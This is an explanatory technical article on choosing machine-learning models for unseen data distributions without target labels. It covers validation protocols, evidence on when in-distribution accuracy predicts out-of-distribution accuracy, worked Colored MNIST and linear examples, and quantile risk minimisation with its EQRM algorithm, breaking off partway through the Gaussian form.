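# Choosing machine-learning models for new data distributions without labelled examples from them: quantile risk minimisation and other trade-off rules

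## The selection problem and the usual ways of handling it

Model selection is the step where a developer who has trained many versions of a model picks one to use. The developer usually scores each version on labelled examples kept back from training and picks the one that scores best. This works if those examples resemble the data the model will be used on. Often they don't, and if labelling the new data first would be too slow or expensive, the developer has to use an indirect rule.

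One example of the problem is a tumour classifier that must work at a new hospital. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) builds a test case from 50 microscope slides of lymph-node tissue, ten from each of five Dutch hospitals. The slides are cut into small patches, and the model must decide whether the centre of each patch contains tumour. Three hospitals supply the training data, about 302,000 patches, and a fourth supplies the validation data. The fifth, chosen because its patches look the most distinctive, represents the new hospital where the model will be used. Most of the variation between hospitals probably comes from differences in how they stain tissue.

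A developer can quickly end up with hundreds of candidate models. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (2026) tries two learning rates with three random seeds each, and keeps a checkpoint (a copy of the model partway through training) every 100 steps of a 10,000-step run. This produces 600 models, before counting the settings specific to each training method.

The choice of model can matter a good deal. When Koh and colleagues tuned their settings on held-out patches from the three training hospitals, the resulting models were 98.7% accurate at those hospitals and 65.8% accurate at the fifth hospital. Tuning on the fourth hospital instead gave 93.2% at the training hospitals and 70.3% at the fifth. The 4.5-point gain is less than two standard errors over ten runs, so it is weak evidence for tuning on the fourth hospital. The variation between runs is more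 informative. Accuracy at the fifth hospital had a standard deviation of 6.4 points across ten runs with identical settings and different random seeds. Some of the models did well everywhere, but Koh and colleagues concluded that the training and validation data could not reliably identify them.

### Risk, domains and the choice that training leaves open

A domain is one source of data with its own distribution, here one hospital. Write P_d for the distribution of inputs x and correct labels y in domain d. The risk of a model f on that domain is its expected loss there:

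R_d(f) = E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ], with (x, y) drawn from P_d,

where the loss ℓ measures how wrong a single prediction is. Lower risk is better. Experiments mostly report accuracy instead, where higher is better.

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same distribution or distributions as the training data, such as new patches from the three training hospitals. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data come from a different one, such as patches from the fourth or fifth hospital. Domain generalisation means training on several labelled domains to do well on unseen ones.

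Training adjusts a model's internal weights to lower a loss, using settings that the developer fixed beforehand, such as the learning rate, the length of the run and the training algorithm. Developers cannot use the training loss to choose many of these settings. For example, several algorithms add a penalty meant to make the model behave similarly across domains. The penalty can only raise the average training loss, so a developer who chose its strength by that loss would always choose zero. Developers therefore need another procedure for choosing settings, called a selection rule. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) defines it as the procedure that turns validation measurements into a choice of settings.

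In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) treat model selection as a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, because it also requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. They consider a domain generalisation algorithm incomplete if it has no selection method.

Five training methods come up again and again as the source of candidates:

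- Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard method, minimises the average loss over the training examples from all domains pooled together.
- GroupDRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss on the worst training domain.
- V-REx, which *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* (2020) introduced, adds a penalty on the variance of the risks across training domains.
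- IRM, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), looks for internal features on which the same final classifier is optimal in every training domain.
- CORAL matches the mean and covariance of the model's internal features across domains.

Most comparisons use one of two benchmarks. DomainBed, by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, began with seven image datasets, nine algorithms and three model-selection protocols. WILDS collects ten datasets with distribution shifts that arise in practice, including tissue slides, wildlife-camera photographs and satellite images.

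The selection step can greatly change a method, as it did on the hospital data. Koh and colleagues searched over penalty strengths for IRM and CORAL and in both cases selected the weakest penalty they tried, which made the two methods as close to ERM as the search range allowed.

### Four validation protocols

Researchers had used three protocols for years, often without saying which. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz separated them and spelled out what each takes for granted.

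Training-domain validation splits every training domain in two, trains on the larger parts, pools the smaller ones and picks the model with the best accuracy on the pool. It takes little compute, since it only scores models that already exist. It assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions. The theory behind it bounds the error on the test domain by the error on the training domains plus a measure of how far apart the two are, so the bound is weak when they are far apart. In practice, ID and OOD accuracy often rise together, as *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) documents, but they can also move in opposite directions. Most studies on recognising human activity from sensors still use this method, according to *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for that field.

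Leave-one-domain-out validation imitates the real task by testing models on domains they weren't trained on. For each group of settings, the developer trains one model per domain with that domain held out, and averages the models' scores on their held-out domains. The developer then trains a final model on all the domains using the settings with the best average. The method assumes that training and test domains are random draws from one distribution over domains, and that the goal is good average performance over that distribution. With three hospitals and 20 groups of settings, it takes 60 training runs plus the final one. Each trial model is also trained on only two hospitals, and the best settings for two may not be the best for three. Because the method selects settings, a developer who has only finished models, all trained on every domain, can't use it without training new ones.

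Oracle validation selects a model using labelled data from the test domain. Such data is unavailable in the setting considered here, but the oracle's choice serves as a reference point. The oracle gap is the difference in OOD accuracy between the model it selects and the one a usable rule selects. Access to the labels has to be limited, since with unlimited access one could train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allowed 20 evaluations on the test domain per algorithm, one for each combination of settings, and scored only the final checkpoint. They note that the result may be too high, because it uses test data, or too low, because the limit excludes candidates that a longer search would have included.

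In a fourth widely used protocol, the developer sets aside a labelled domain that is neither a training domain nor the test domain and picks the model that does best there. Koh and colleagues used the fourth hospital this way. The protocol assumes that the shift from training to validation data is similar enough to the shift from training to test data that the candidates rank in the same order on both. Accuracy can still differ between the two, as it did in the hospital case, where ERM averaged 84.9% at the fourth hospital and 70.3% at the fifth.

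Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, compared this protocol with training-domain validation. In one experiment they added a misleading feature to intensive-care records, a copy of the outcome that was right 80% to 100% of the time in the training regions, 50% in the validation region and 10% in the test region. ERM's AUROC in the test region (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) was 0.305 when they selected on the training regions and 0.678 when they selected on the validation region. But they had deliberately set the feature's accuracy in the validation region between its accuracy in the training and test regions. On unaltered chest X-rays, where the validation set was just another hospital's data, ERM did no better under this protocol (0.845, against 0.862 for training-domain validation).

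Researchers have not settled on one protocol. In *OoD-Bench*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2021) used three, following the custom for each dataset: training-domain validation for some, a separate OOD domain for others, and the test domain for the rest. Accuracies from different papers are therefore hard to compare, even on the same data.

### What each situation permits

A developer with labelled data from a single source has few options. Leaving one domain out would leave nothing to train on, and there are no other domains to compare. The developer can hold out part of the data, or rotate which part is held out (cross-validation), but both methods measure only ID accuracy. Any claim about other hospitals then depends on an assumption about what will change. A common assumption is that the relation between input and label stays fixed while the mix of inputs changes, but stays within some distance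 of the training data. The developer can also average several models instead of choosing one, because averaging needs no domain labels.

With several labelled domains, all the usable protocols above become available, though setting aside a domain for validation leaves one fewer for training. The developer can also measure how a model's risk varies across domains and choose by the worst value, the variance or a quantile. Quantile risk minimisation needs data of this kind, as do scores that weigh accuracy against stability. How well this variation can be estimated depends on the number of domains. The tissue dataset's 302,000 training patches come from three hospitals, so they provide only three data points for estimating how risk varies between hospitals.

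Sometimes the developer also has unlabelled inputs from the target, such as slides from the new hospital that no pathologist has yet marked. Training in this setting is called unsupervised domain adaptation, and it usually assumes a large unlabelled set and the ability to train a separate model for each target. Selection requires less, because the developer can run the finished candidates on the new inputs and estimate their accuracy from their predictions, for instance from how confident the predictions are or how often the candidates agree. Such estimates are possible even when there is only one labelled source and therefore no way to make comparisons across domains.

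### Colored MNIST, a worked example

The protocols differ most clearly on Colored MNIST, an artificial dataset from *Invariant Risk Minimization*. It is built from MNIST, a standard collection of grey handwritten digits, by labelling digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1. A random quarter of the labels are then flipped, so a model that separates the two groups perfectly by shape is right 75% of the time. Next, digits with label 1 are coloured red and those with label 0 green. Finally, the colours are swapped at random for 20% of the digits in the first training domain, 10% in the second and 90% in the test domain.

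Colour therefore agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the two training domains, but only 10% of the time in the test domain. It is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere. When colour and shape disagree in either training domain, colour is more often right, so even a model with access to both does better in training by following colour.

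In this example, one candidate model uses only colour, the other uses only shape, and the training domains are equal in size.

| Protocol | Colour model scores | Shape model scores | Model picked | Its test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85% | 75% | Colour | 10% |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 85% | 75% | Colour | 10% |
| Oracle validation | 10% | 75% | Shape | 75% |
| Separate OOD domain where colour agrees with the label in a share q of cases | q | 75% | Shape if q is below 75%, otherwise colour | 75% or 10% |

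Leaving one domain out doesn't help because the two training domains share the same misleading pattern. A model that learns to rely on colour in one also does well on the other. A separate OOD domain helps only if colour is a poor enough predictor there, which the developer would have to know or guess.

Results from trained networks roughly match this arithmetic. In the DomainBed experiments, ERM scored 10.0% in the test domain under both training-domain and leave-one-domain-out validation, and IRM scored 10.1% and 10.0%. Under oracle validation, ERM reached 30.0% and IRM 65.2%. The IRM search therefore produced models that largely ignored colour, but neither usable protocol selected them. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reported 66.9% for IRM against 17.1% for ERM, but Zhang and colleagues note that work on Colored MNIST has used the test domain for selection.

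Unlabelled test images would reveal that something had changed. Among the digits 5 to 9, 65% and 70% are red in the two training domains, but only 30% are red in the test domain, so the colour model and the shape model would start to disagree on most images. This disagreement would not by itself show which model had gone wrong.

Choosing by the worst training domain also fails, since the colour model's worst result is 80% and the shape model's is 75%. The only evidence against the colour model in the labelled training data is that its accuracy differs by ten points between the two domains, while the shape model's is the same in both. V-REx uses this kind of difference by penalising variance in risk across domains. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, a stronger penalty led networks on this dataset to rely on shape instead of colour, but raised their training risk.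 Choosing the shape model here means giving up ten points of ID accuracy, and no labelled example available before deployment can confirm that this trade-off is worthwhile.

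## Why validation on familiar data, or on one other shifted dataset, can mislead

Validation on familiar data at first seemed more reliable for real datasets than for Colored MNIST. Two large studies from 2021 and 2022 found that models with higher in-distribution accuracy usually had higher out-of-distribution accuracy, or at least no lower.

### The case for choosing by ID accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues, in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks, and plotted each model's in-distribution accuracy against its accuracy on shifted data. The points lay close to a straight line after both accuracies were rescaled with the probit transform (the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution), which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. The line explained 99.7% of the variation between models when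 the shifted data was a newly collected version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and 98.4% when it was satellite images from later years. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, at 88% for models pretrained on other images and 54% for models trained from scratch.

Researchers call this relation "accuracy on the line". Changing a model's size, regularisation, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. Where this holds, the candidates rank in the same order on the new data, so a developer can ignore the shift when choosing a model.

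Miller and colleagues also reported exceptions, including the tumour data from the previous section. Among models with 95% ID accuracy, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The spread remained when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs.

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022), in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*, tested the idea more widely. They fine-tuned (trained further) more than 31,000 networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, across 172 pairs of ID and OOD datasets. ID and OOD accuracy followed a clear line for only some pairs, but they never found that better ID accuracy went systematically with worse OOD accuracy. Among the measures available from ID data, including calibration and robustness to artificial corruptions, ID accuracy best predicted OOD accuracy. They concluded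 that maximising ID accuracy was still a good strategy.

This advice depends heavily on accuracy on the new distribution not falling as ID accuracy rises. If it does fall, choosing by ID accuracy selects one of the worst candidates, whereas if the two are unrelated, the choice is no worse than random.

### Inverse relations on real data

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found trends in the tumour dataset where performance on shifted data fell as performance on familiar data rose. They started from ten DenseNet-121 networks (a standard image architecture) that Koh and colleagues had trained with different random seeds. They retrained only the last layer of each network, from ten random starts and for each number of epochs (passes through the training data) from 1 to 10, which produced 1,000 ERM models.

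They then repeated the retraining with a method designed to produce more varied models. It trains 24 copies of the last layer at once and minimises

L = L_classification + λ · L_diversity, with λ = 10.

The gradient of each copy's highest class score with respect to the network's features shows which features would most change that copy's prediction. The diversity term sums the dot products of these gradients over all pairs of copies and all training images, so minimising it pushes the copies to rely on different features. The method added 24,000 models to the comparison.

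Because accuracy at the new hospital depends so much on the pretraining seed, Teney and colleagues examined each network separately. The number of epochs affected the results, but the retraining seed made little difference. For nearly every network, the ERM models with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. These models had such similar ID accuracies that the pattern was sometimes visible only in close-up plots. It was obvious among the diversified models, which covered a much wider range. Their OOD accuracy rose with ID accuracy up to a point, then fell as ID accuracy increased further. The pattern was less clear for some networks, because even the diversified models left much of the range empty.

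All of these models were linear classifiers on frozen features. Teney and colleagues had not applied the diversity method to whole networks, which would take far more computation. They did train whole networks by ordinary methods on some of five further datasets, using ten seeds and recording accuracy after every epoch. They report inverse relations on four of the five.

| Dataset | Task | Relation between ID and OOD performance |
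|---|---|---|
| Preprint abstracts | Predict a paper's category in a different period | Clear trade-off, both within training runs and between methods |
| Waterbirds | Classify birds after the usual backgrounds are swapped | Clear trade-off |
| CivilComments | Detect toxic comments about different groups | Trade-off when fine-tuning the whole network, very little when training only the last layer |
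| Yearbook portraits | Classify portraits from a different period as male or female | Mostly positive, with a small trade-off among the most accurate models |
| Hospital records | Predict readmission in a different period | Mostly positive |

The results on four of the five datasets are weaker evidence than that count suggests. Waterbirds is a synthetic dataset built to contain the reversal, and the trade-off on the portraits is small. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the OOD score is also accuracy on the group the model does worst on, which can fall while average accuracy rises. The preprint abstracts are the most convincing of the five because the shift is just the passage of time. Teney and colleagues concluded that ID validation was a poor guide on those data, both for deciding when to stop training and for choosing between methods.

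### Five patterns, and how a study can miss one

Teney and colleagues describe five patterns that can appear in plots of out-of-distribution accuracy against in-distribution accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had already observed the first four.

- **Rising line.** The shift is mild, and the model with the best ID accuracy is also the best or nearly the best OOD.
- **Vertical line.** Models have almost the same ID accuracy but very different OOD accuracy. Several features predict the label in training, and the training data don't settle which of them a model should use. This is called underspecification.
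- **Flat line at low OOD accuracy.** The shift is so severe that no model does well, whatever its ID accuracy.
- **No clear trend.** The cause is again underspecification, but the models also differ in ID accuracy, for instance because the task is hard and some training runs end in poor solutions.
- **Falling line.** The best ID model and the best OOD model are different models. Teney and colleagues call this misspecification, because the training objective itself rewards relying on the wrong features.

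They suggest that the pattern depends on the size of the shift, from a rising line under the mildest shifts to a flat one under the most extreme, though they call this ordering informal. The ordering would help a developer who could measure the shift in advance. But without labels from the new data, the developer can't draw the plot, so can't tell which pattern applies.

A study's design can also hide a trade-off between performance on familiar and shifted data. To show this, Teney and colleagues plotted only those of their ERM models trained for ten epochs, with all ten pretrained networks together. The points formed a vertical line like the one Wenzel and colleagues had reported. Fixing the number of epochs had removed most of the variation that produced the trade-off, and the large differences between the pooled networks hid the rest. Testing many architectures doesn't necessarily help,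 since different architectures often learn similar features.

Discarding models with lower ID accuracy has a similar effect. Teney and colleagues criticise Angarano and colleagues' comparison of image architectures because it used training-domain validation, which excluded every model whose ID accuracy was below the maximum. If some of those models were better OOD, the comparison could not have shown it. Teney and colleagues make the same criticism of a benchmark on which Lynch and colleagues found no correlation between ID and OOD performance after tuning every method to 98–99% ID accuracy. With so little variation in ID accuracy, any correlation would have been hard to detect.

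This weakens the earlier evidence that inverse relations don't occur, but it doesn't show that they are common. Teney and colleagues say the frequency of such relations is difficult to estimate.

### A linear example

A regression with two inputs shows how an inverse relation can arise. X1 is a cause of Y, the quantity to predict, and Y is a cause of X2:

Y = X1 + N_Y
X2 = Y + N_2

All variables have mean zero. X1 and the noise terms N_Y and N_2 are independent, with variances 1, 2 and s respectively, and only s differs between domains. For example, Y could be the severity of a disease, X1 a risk factor and X2 a laboratory reading, with s depending on how noisy each hospital's equipment is.

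The model predicts b1·X1 + b2·X2. Substituting the two equations gives its error:

Y − b1·X1 − b2·X2 = (1 − b1 − b2)·X1 + (1 − b2)·N_Y − b2·N_2

The three terms are independent, so the expected squared error is the sum of their variances:

R(b1, b2) = (b1 + b2 − 1)² + 2(b2 − 1)² + s·b2²

Suppose that s = 1 in training. The model with the lowest risk then has weights b1 = 1/3 and b2 = 2/3, and its risk is 0.67. The causal model, with weights 1 and 0, does not use the laboratory reading and has a risk of 2 in every domain. The first model will therefore score much better in any validation on ID data.

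At a hospital where s = 10, the first model's risk is 4.67 and the causal model's is still 2. In general, the first model's risk is 2/9 + 4s/9, which equals 2 when s = 4, so the first model is the better choice only below that noise level.

A developer would usually also have candidates between these two. The table gives the risks of five models whose weights add up to 1.

| Weight on X2 | Risk at s = 1 (training) | Risk at s = 3 | Risk at s = 10 |
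|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (causal model) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/6 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 1.67 |
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 2.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 3.00 |
| 2/3 (best ID fit) | 0.67 | 1.56 | 4.67 |

Training risk falls with each row of the table. At s = 10, risk falls at first and then climbs steeply, the same pattern Teney and colleagues found in the tumour data. The best model for the noisy hospital still uses the laboratory reading a little. ID validation would choose the last model in the table, whose risk at that hospital is almost three times that of the best model.

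Teney and colleagues prove a more general result for linear regression with any number of features. As here, some features help to determine the target, while others are the target plus noise whose size depends on the domain. Adding another of these noisy features always lowers ID risk, but it raises OOD risk if the noise changes enough between the two distributions. A trade-off can therefore arise even in a very simple model.

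### How common are inverse relations?

Teney and colleagues found more examples in other researchers' results, including results on three benchmarks that test whether one sentence follows from another. Later studies examined when such cases arise and why benchmarks rarely show them.

Wrong labels in the training data are one reason that in-distribution (ID) accuracy can be a misleading guide to out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST until they fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. ID and OOD accuracy rose together when few labels were wrong, but the relation turned negative when many were. They then trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which they had tied the label to the geographic region and added label noise with probability 0.5. ID and OOD accuracy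 were inversely related among models that fitted all the noisy labels. The relation was positive without the noise, and positive but weaker among models that didn't fit all the noisy labels because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or smaller size.

The features that truly predict the label can't account for a wrong label, so a model that memorises wrong labels has to put weight on irrelevant features, which may change in new data. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a linear classifier misclassifies a shifted example with probability at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. In their linear simulations with noisy labels, a larger training set raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data.

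Noise with probability 0.5 is far more than most developers would tolerate, so the satellite result mainly shows that the effect can happen. The early-stopping result is more useful in practice, because it suggests that ID accuracy is a safer guide when none of the candidates has memorised its training set.

Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks show accuracy on the line, where models that do better on familiar data also do better on shifted data, because the benchmarks leave out harmful shifts. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, they derive necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to reveal that a model relies on spurious features, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. Most of the leading datasets they audited still displayed it, so they conclude that those datasets are poor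 tests of whether a method avoids spurious features.

An earlier paper by Salaudeen, Chiou and Koyejo, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, states one such condition in simpler terms, which is that the non-causal correlation must either reverse in the new data or become much noisier relative to its signal. In the linear example, this corresponds to s rising above 4. If a benchmark's test hospital had s = 3, the best ID fit would rank above the causal model, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that relying on the laboratory reading was safe.

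Pooling OOD examples can also hide the problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, trained between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset and searched the OOD data for subsets on which ID and OOD accuracy were negatively correlated. On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation across models was 0.86 for the full set of 71,433 images but −0.60 for a subset of 55,000. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower contained about 40% of the images from the fifth hospital in the tumour data, but only 6% in PACS, where the shift is from photographs and paintings to sketches.

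A search for negative correlations will tend to find some, so the results need checking. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues chose the subsets with one group of models and measured the correlations on another. Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation, and the examples misclassified most often had a correlation near zero, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the negative correlations. When the two groups of models came from different architecture families, the negative correlations changed in strength but the conclusions held. The X-ray subset also differed from the full set in recorded attributes such as sex, race and certain lung conditions. Most of the other datasets lacked such information, so it is hard to say what their selected images have in common.

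The two sides partly disagree about what counts as a failure. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the view, which they attribute to Wenzel and colleagues, that a correlation isn't spurious if it holds across the OOD data as a whole, so a model is right to use it. They answer that such a correlation can still harm the people or cases for which it fails, and that an average won't reveal this. In one version of their abstract, they say the positive line is often an artefact of pooling. In the conference version, they say only that it can be one, which fits the PACS result better.

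Choosing by ID accuracy will usually give a developer a good model if the new data resemble the pooled benchmark data, but it may give a bad one if they consist mostly of the cases in one of these subsets. Finding the subsets took labelled OOD data and hundreds or thousands of trained models, so a developer without labels can't use this method to detect the risk.

### Why another shifted dataset may not help

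Validating on labelled data from another shifted domain works fairly well in the linear example if the validation hospital has the same kind of shift as the target. At s = 3, the best of the five models puts a weight of 1/3 on the laboratory reading. Its risk at s = 10 is 2.00, compared with 4.67 for the ID choice and 1.67 for the best model at s = 10.

But suppose the risk factor X1 varies more widely at the validation hospital, while the equipment is as good as in training. The variance of X1 multiplies only the first term of the risk formula, and that term is zero for all five models because each model's weights add up to 1. Although the validation data are shifted, the models would therefore rank exactly as they do on the training data, and the developer would learn nothing about the shift that matters.

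Something similar happens with language models that answer questions about a text. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) ranked models trained on SQuAD, a popular question-answering dataset, by their accuracy on five other datasets. They also ranked the models by how much they relied on known shortcuts, such as picking an answer because it is near words from the question. They measured this reliance by comparing accuracy on questions that a shortcut can solve with accuracy on questions that it can't. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and around 0 for unrelated ones.

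| Dataset used to rank the models | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD validation data (ID) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

Three of the out-of-distribution datasets worked slightly better for validation than in-distribution data, and two worked much worse. Even a dataset that ranked models well overall could misrank the top ones, and those are what matter for selection. Choosing the model that scored best on NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean choosing one that relied on shortcuts 23% more.

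One reason validation on another dataset can mislead is that datasets can share shortcuts, as the two training domains of Colored MNIST do. Štefánik and colleagues found that models trained on TriviaQA or SearchQA relied on the same shortcuts about five times as much as a model trained on SQuAD. Yet TriviaQA was the best dataset for exposing shortcut reliance, so a developer can't easily predict which datasets will make good validation sets. The study covers a fairly small set of models and five shortcuts, and it measures reliance on shortcuts rather than accuracy on a final target.

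Repeated use of the same shifted test set causes a further problem. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020) studied VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images, in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*. Its designers divided the data so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test. If "yes" is the usual answer in training, for example, "no" is often the usual answer in the test. The benchmark has no official validation set, and most researchers had used the test set to choose their models.

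As a result, many published methods had come to exploit the reversal, either by design or through tuning. Teney, Kafle and colleagues showed the extent of the problem by testing deliberately useless methods. One ignored the image and drew answers at random, favouring those that had been rare in training. Such methods beat the best published results on some types of question. Teney and colleagues call this a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

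Reusing any validation set carries some of this risk, but they argue that it is greater with OOD data. The settings that suit one shift may differ greatly from those that suit the training data, so tuning can adapt a model heavily to that shift. VQA-CP is an extreme case because its shift is so regular that a simple trick can exploit it. A developer who compares a few finished models once on another hospital's data runs much less risk than one who tunes hundreds of settings against it.

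The choice of score can also mislead, even on data with the right shift. Perplexity, a common score for language models, is lower when a model gives the correct output a higher probability. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) found that perplexity and accuracy mostly improved together on ID data. On OOD data, the checkpoint with the best accuracy had one of the worst perplexities, because a model that grows more confident can stay about as accurate while its mistakes raise its perplexity more. Selecting by perplexity can therefore lead to a different model than selecting by accuracy.

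Some evidence also favours validating on other shifted data. For tasks with several OOD datasets, Wenzel and colleagues averaged each model's accuracy over all of them except the one they wanted to predict. This average was the best predictor they found, and it added considerable information beyond ID accuracy. Averaging over several shifts makes it less likely that one unrepresentative dataset determines which model is chosen. However, this approach requires labelled data from several domains, and an average gives no special weight to the domains where a model does badly. Teney and colleagues mention quantile risk minimisation, in which the developer sets the trade-off directly, as a way to avoid relying on either ID or OOD validation data.

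## Quantile risk minimisation, step by step

In quantile risk minimisation (QRM), a developer chooses the share of domains in which a model must do well, then looks for the model with the lowest upper limit on risk across that share. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues proposed QRM in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022) as a compromise between two older goals, low average risk and low worst-case risk.

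### Average, worst case and quantile

Each of these goals reduces a model's risks across domains to one number. Let Q be the distribution over domains that supplies both training and test domains. The average-case goal is to find the model f that minimises

E[ R_d(f) ], with d drawn from Q.

Averaging a model's error across domains can hide bad failures in some of them. In *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) point out that a classifier with an average error of 25% could make no mistakes in three-quarters of domains and get everything wrong in the rest.

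The worst-case goal is to minimise the largest value of R_d(f) over all possible domains. Doing this from a limited set of training domains requires assumptions about how the others may differ. Minimising the worst case also tends to produce overcautious models, because one very unlikely domain can determine which model is chosen.

For QRM, the developer picks a share α between 0 and 1. A model's α-quantile risk is the lowest level that its risk stays at or below with probability at least α:

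q_α(f) = the smallest t for which P( R_d(f) ≤ t ) ≥ α, with d drawn from Q.

QRM minimises q_α(f). If a tumour classifier has a 0.9-quantile risk of 0.3, its risk is 0.3 or less at 90% of hospitals. Financial analysts call the same quantity, applied to investment losses, value at risk.

Q is usually unknown and very complicated, since hospitals can differ in staining, scanners, patients and much else. Eastwood and colleagues avoid modelling it. A model has a single risk in each domain, so its risks over domains drawn from Q form a distribution of plain numbers, called the model's risk distribution. The developer only needs to estimate this distribution, which differs between models because a change in staining may ruin one classifier and hardly affect another.

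Setting α = 1 minimises the worst-case risk, ignoring domains with zero probability. Setting α = 0.5 minimises the median risk. This is equivalent to minimising the average risk if each model's mean risk equals its median risk, but the two often differ because a few high-risk domains can raise the mean without changing the median.

QRM takes no account of how bad things get beyond the quantile. At α = 0.9, a model with a risk of 0.30 in 90% of domains and 5 in the rest beats a model with a risk of 0.31 everywhere. (The superquantile, which averages the risks in the tail, doesn't have this problem.)

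The linear example from the previous section shows the effect of α when the distribution is known. A model with weight w on the laboratory reading and 1 − w on the risk factor has a risk of 2(1 − w)² + s·w². This risk rises with the noise level s, so its α-quantile is the risk at the α-quantile of s, written s_α. The weight that minimises this quantile is w = 2/(2 + s_α). Suppose s has a median of 1, a 0.9-quantile of 3 and a 0.99-quantile of 10.

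| α | s_α | Best weight on the laboratory reading | α-quantile risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.17 | 1.67 |

Setting α = 0.5 gives the best in-distribution fit. As α rises, weight shifts gradually from the reading to the risk factor. If s has no upper limit, the solution approaches the causal model as α approaches 1.

### The EQRM algorithm

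In practice the developer has only the risks on m training domains. Empirical QRM (EQRM) estimates the quantile from these and trains the model to lower it. Each training step has four parts:

1. Compute the model's average loss on examples from each training domain, which gives m estimated risks.
2. Fit a distribution to the m risks.
3. Read off the α-quantile of the fitted distribution.
4. Adjust the model's weights slightly in the direction that lowers this quantile (a gradient step).

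The model changes with every step, so the algorithm has to refit the distribution each time. Eastwood and colleagues used two ways of fitting it. The simpler one assumes that the risks follow a Gaussian (normal) distribution and needs only their mean μ and standard deviation σ. The other, kernel density estimation, makes no assumption about the overall shape. It places a small bell curve on each observed risk R_i and averages the curves, so the estimated probability of a risk at or below t is

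F(t) = (1/m) · Σ Φ( (t − R_i)/h ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the curves. There is no simple formula for the quantile of this distribution, so the algorithm finds it by repeatedly halving an interval that contains it.

### Why the estimate needs smoothing

A cruder estimate would give each of the m observed risks a probability of 1/m and every other value a probability of zero. This assumes that no test domain can be worse than the worst training domain. With five domains, the α-quantile would be the largest observed risk for every α above 0.8, so developers who wanted 81% and 99% assurance would both in effect be using GroupDRO and would get the same model.

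Because a bell curve has no upper end, the smoothed distribution gives some probability to risks above the largest one observed, and the estimated quantile grows without limit as α approaches 1. The idea of extrapolating beyond the observed risks comes from *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, which assumes that test domains may vary in the same ways as the training domains, but more widely.

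How far the upper tail extends depends on the bandwidth, and the developer has to choose a rule for setting it. Eastwood and colleagues tried three:

- The Gaussian-optimal rule sets h = (4/(3m))^0.2 · σ.
- Silverman's rule, in the form they used, sets h = m^(−0.2) · min(σ, IQR/1.34), where IQR is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the risks.
- The median heuristic sets h to the median distance between pairs of risks.

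Silverman's rule worked very well, the Gaussian-optimal rule worked well and the median heuristic worked poorly. However, Silverman's rule can remove the smoothing even when the risks differ. If four domains have a risk of 0.3 and the fifth has a risk of 0.9, the IQR is zero, so h is also zero. Under the Gaussian-optimal rule, h is zero only when all the risks are equal. Eastwood and colleagues need this property for their proof that EQRM equalises risks as α approaches 1, and they recommend the Gaussian-optimal rule for that purpose.

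Five risks contain little information about the worst 1% of domains, so at high α the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the tail.

### The Gaussian form and its relation to V-REx

With the Gaussian estimator, the quantity to minimise is

μ + Φ⁻¹(α) · σ.

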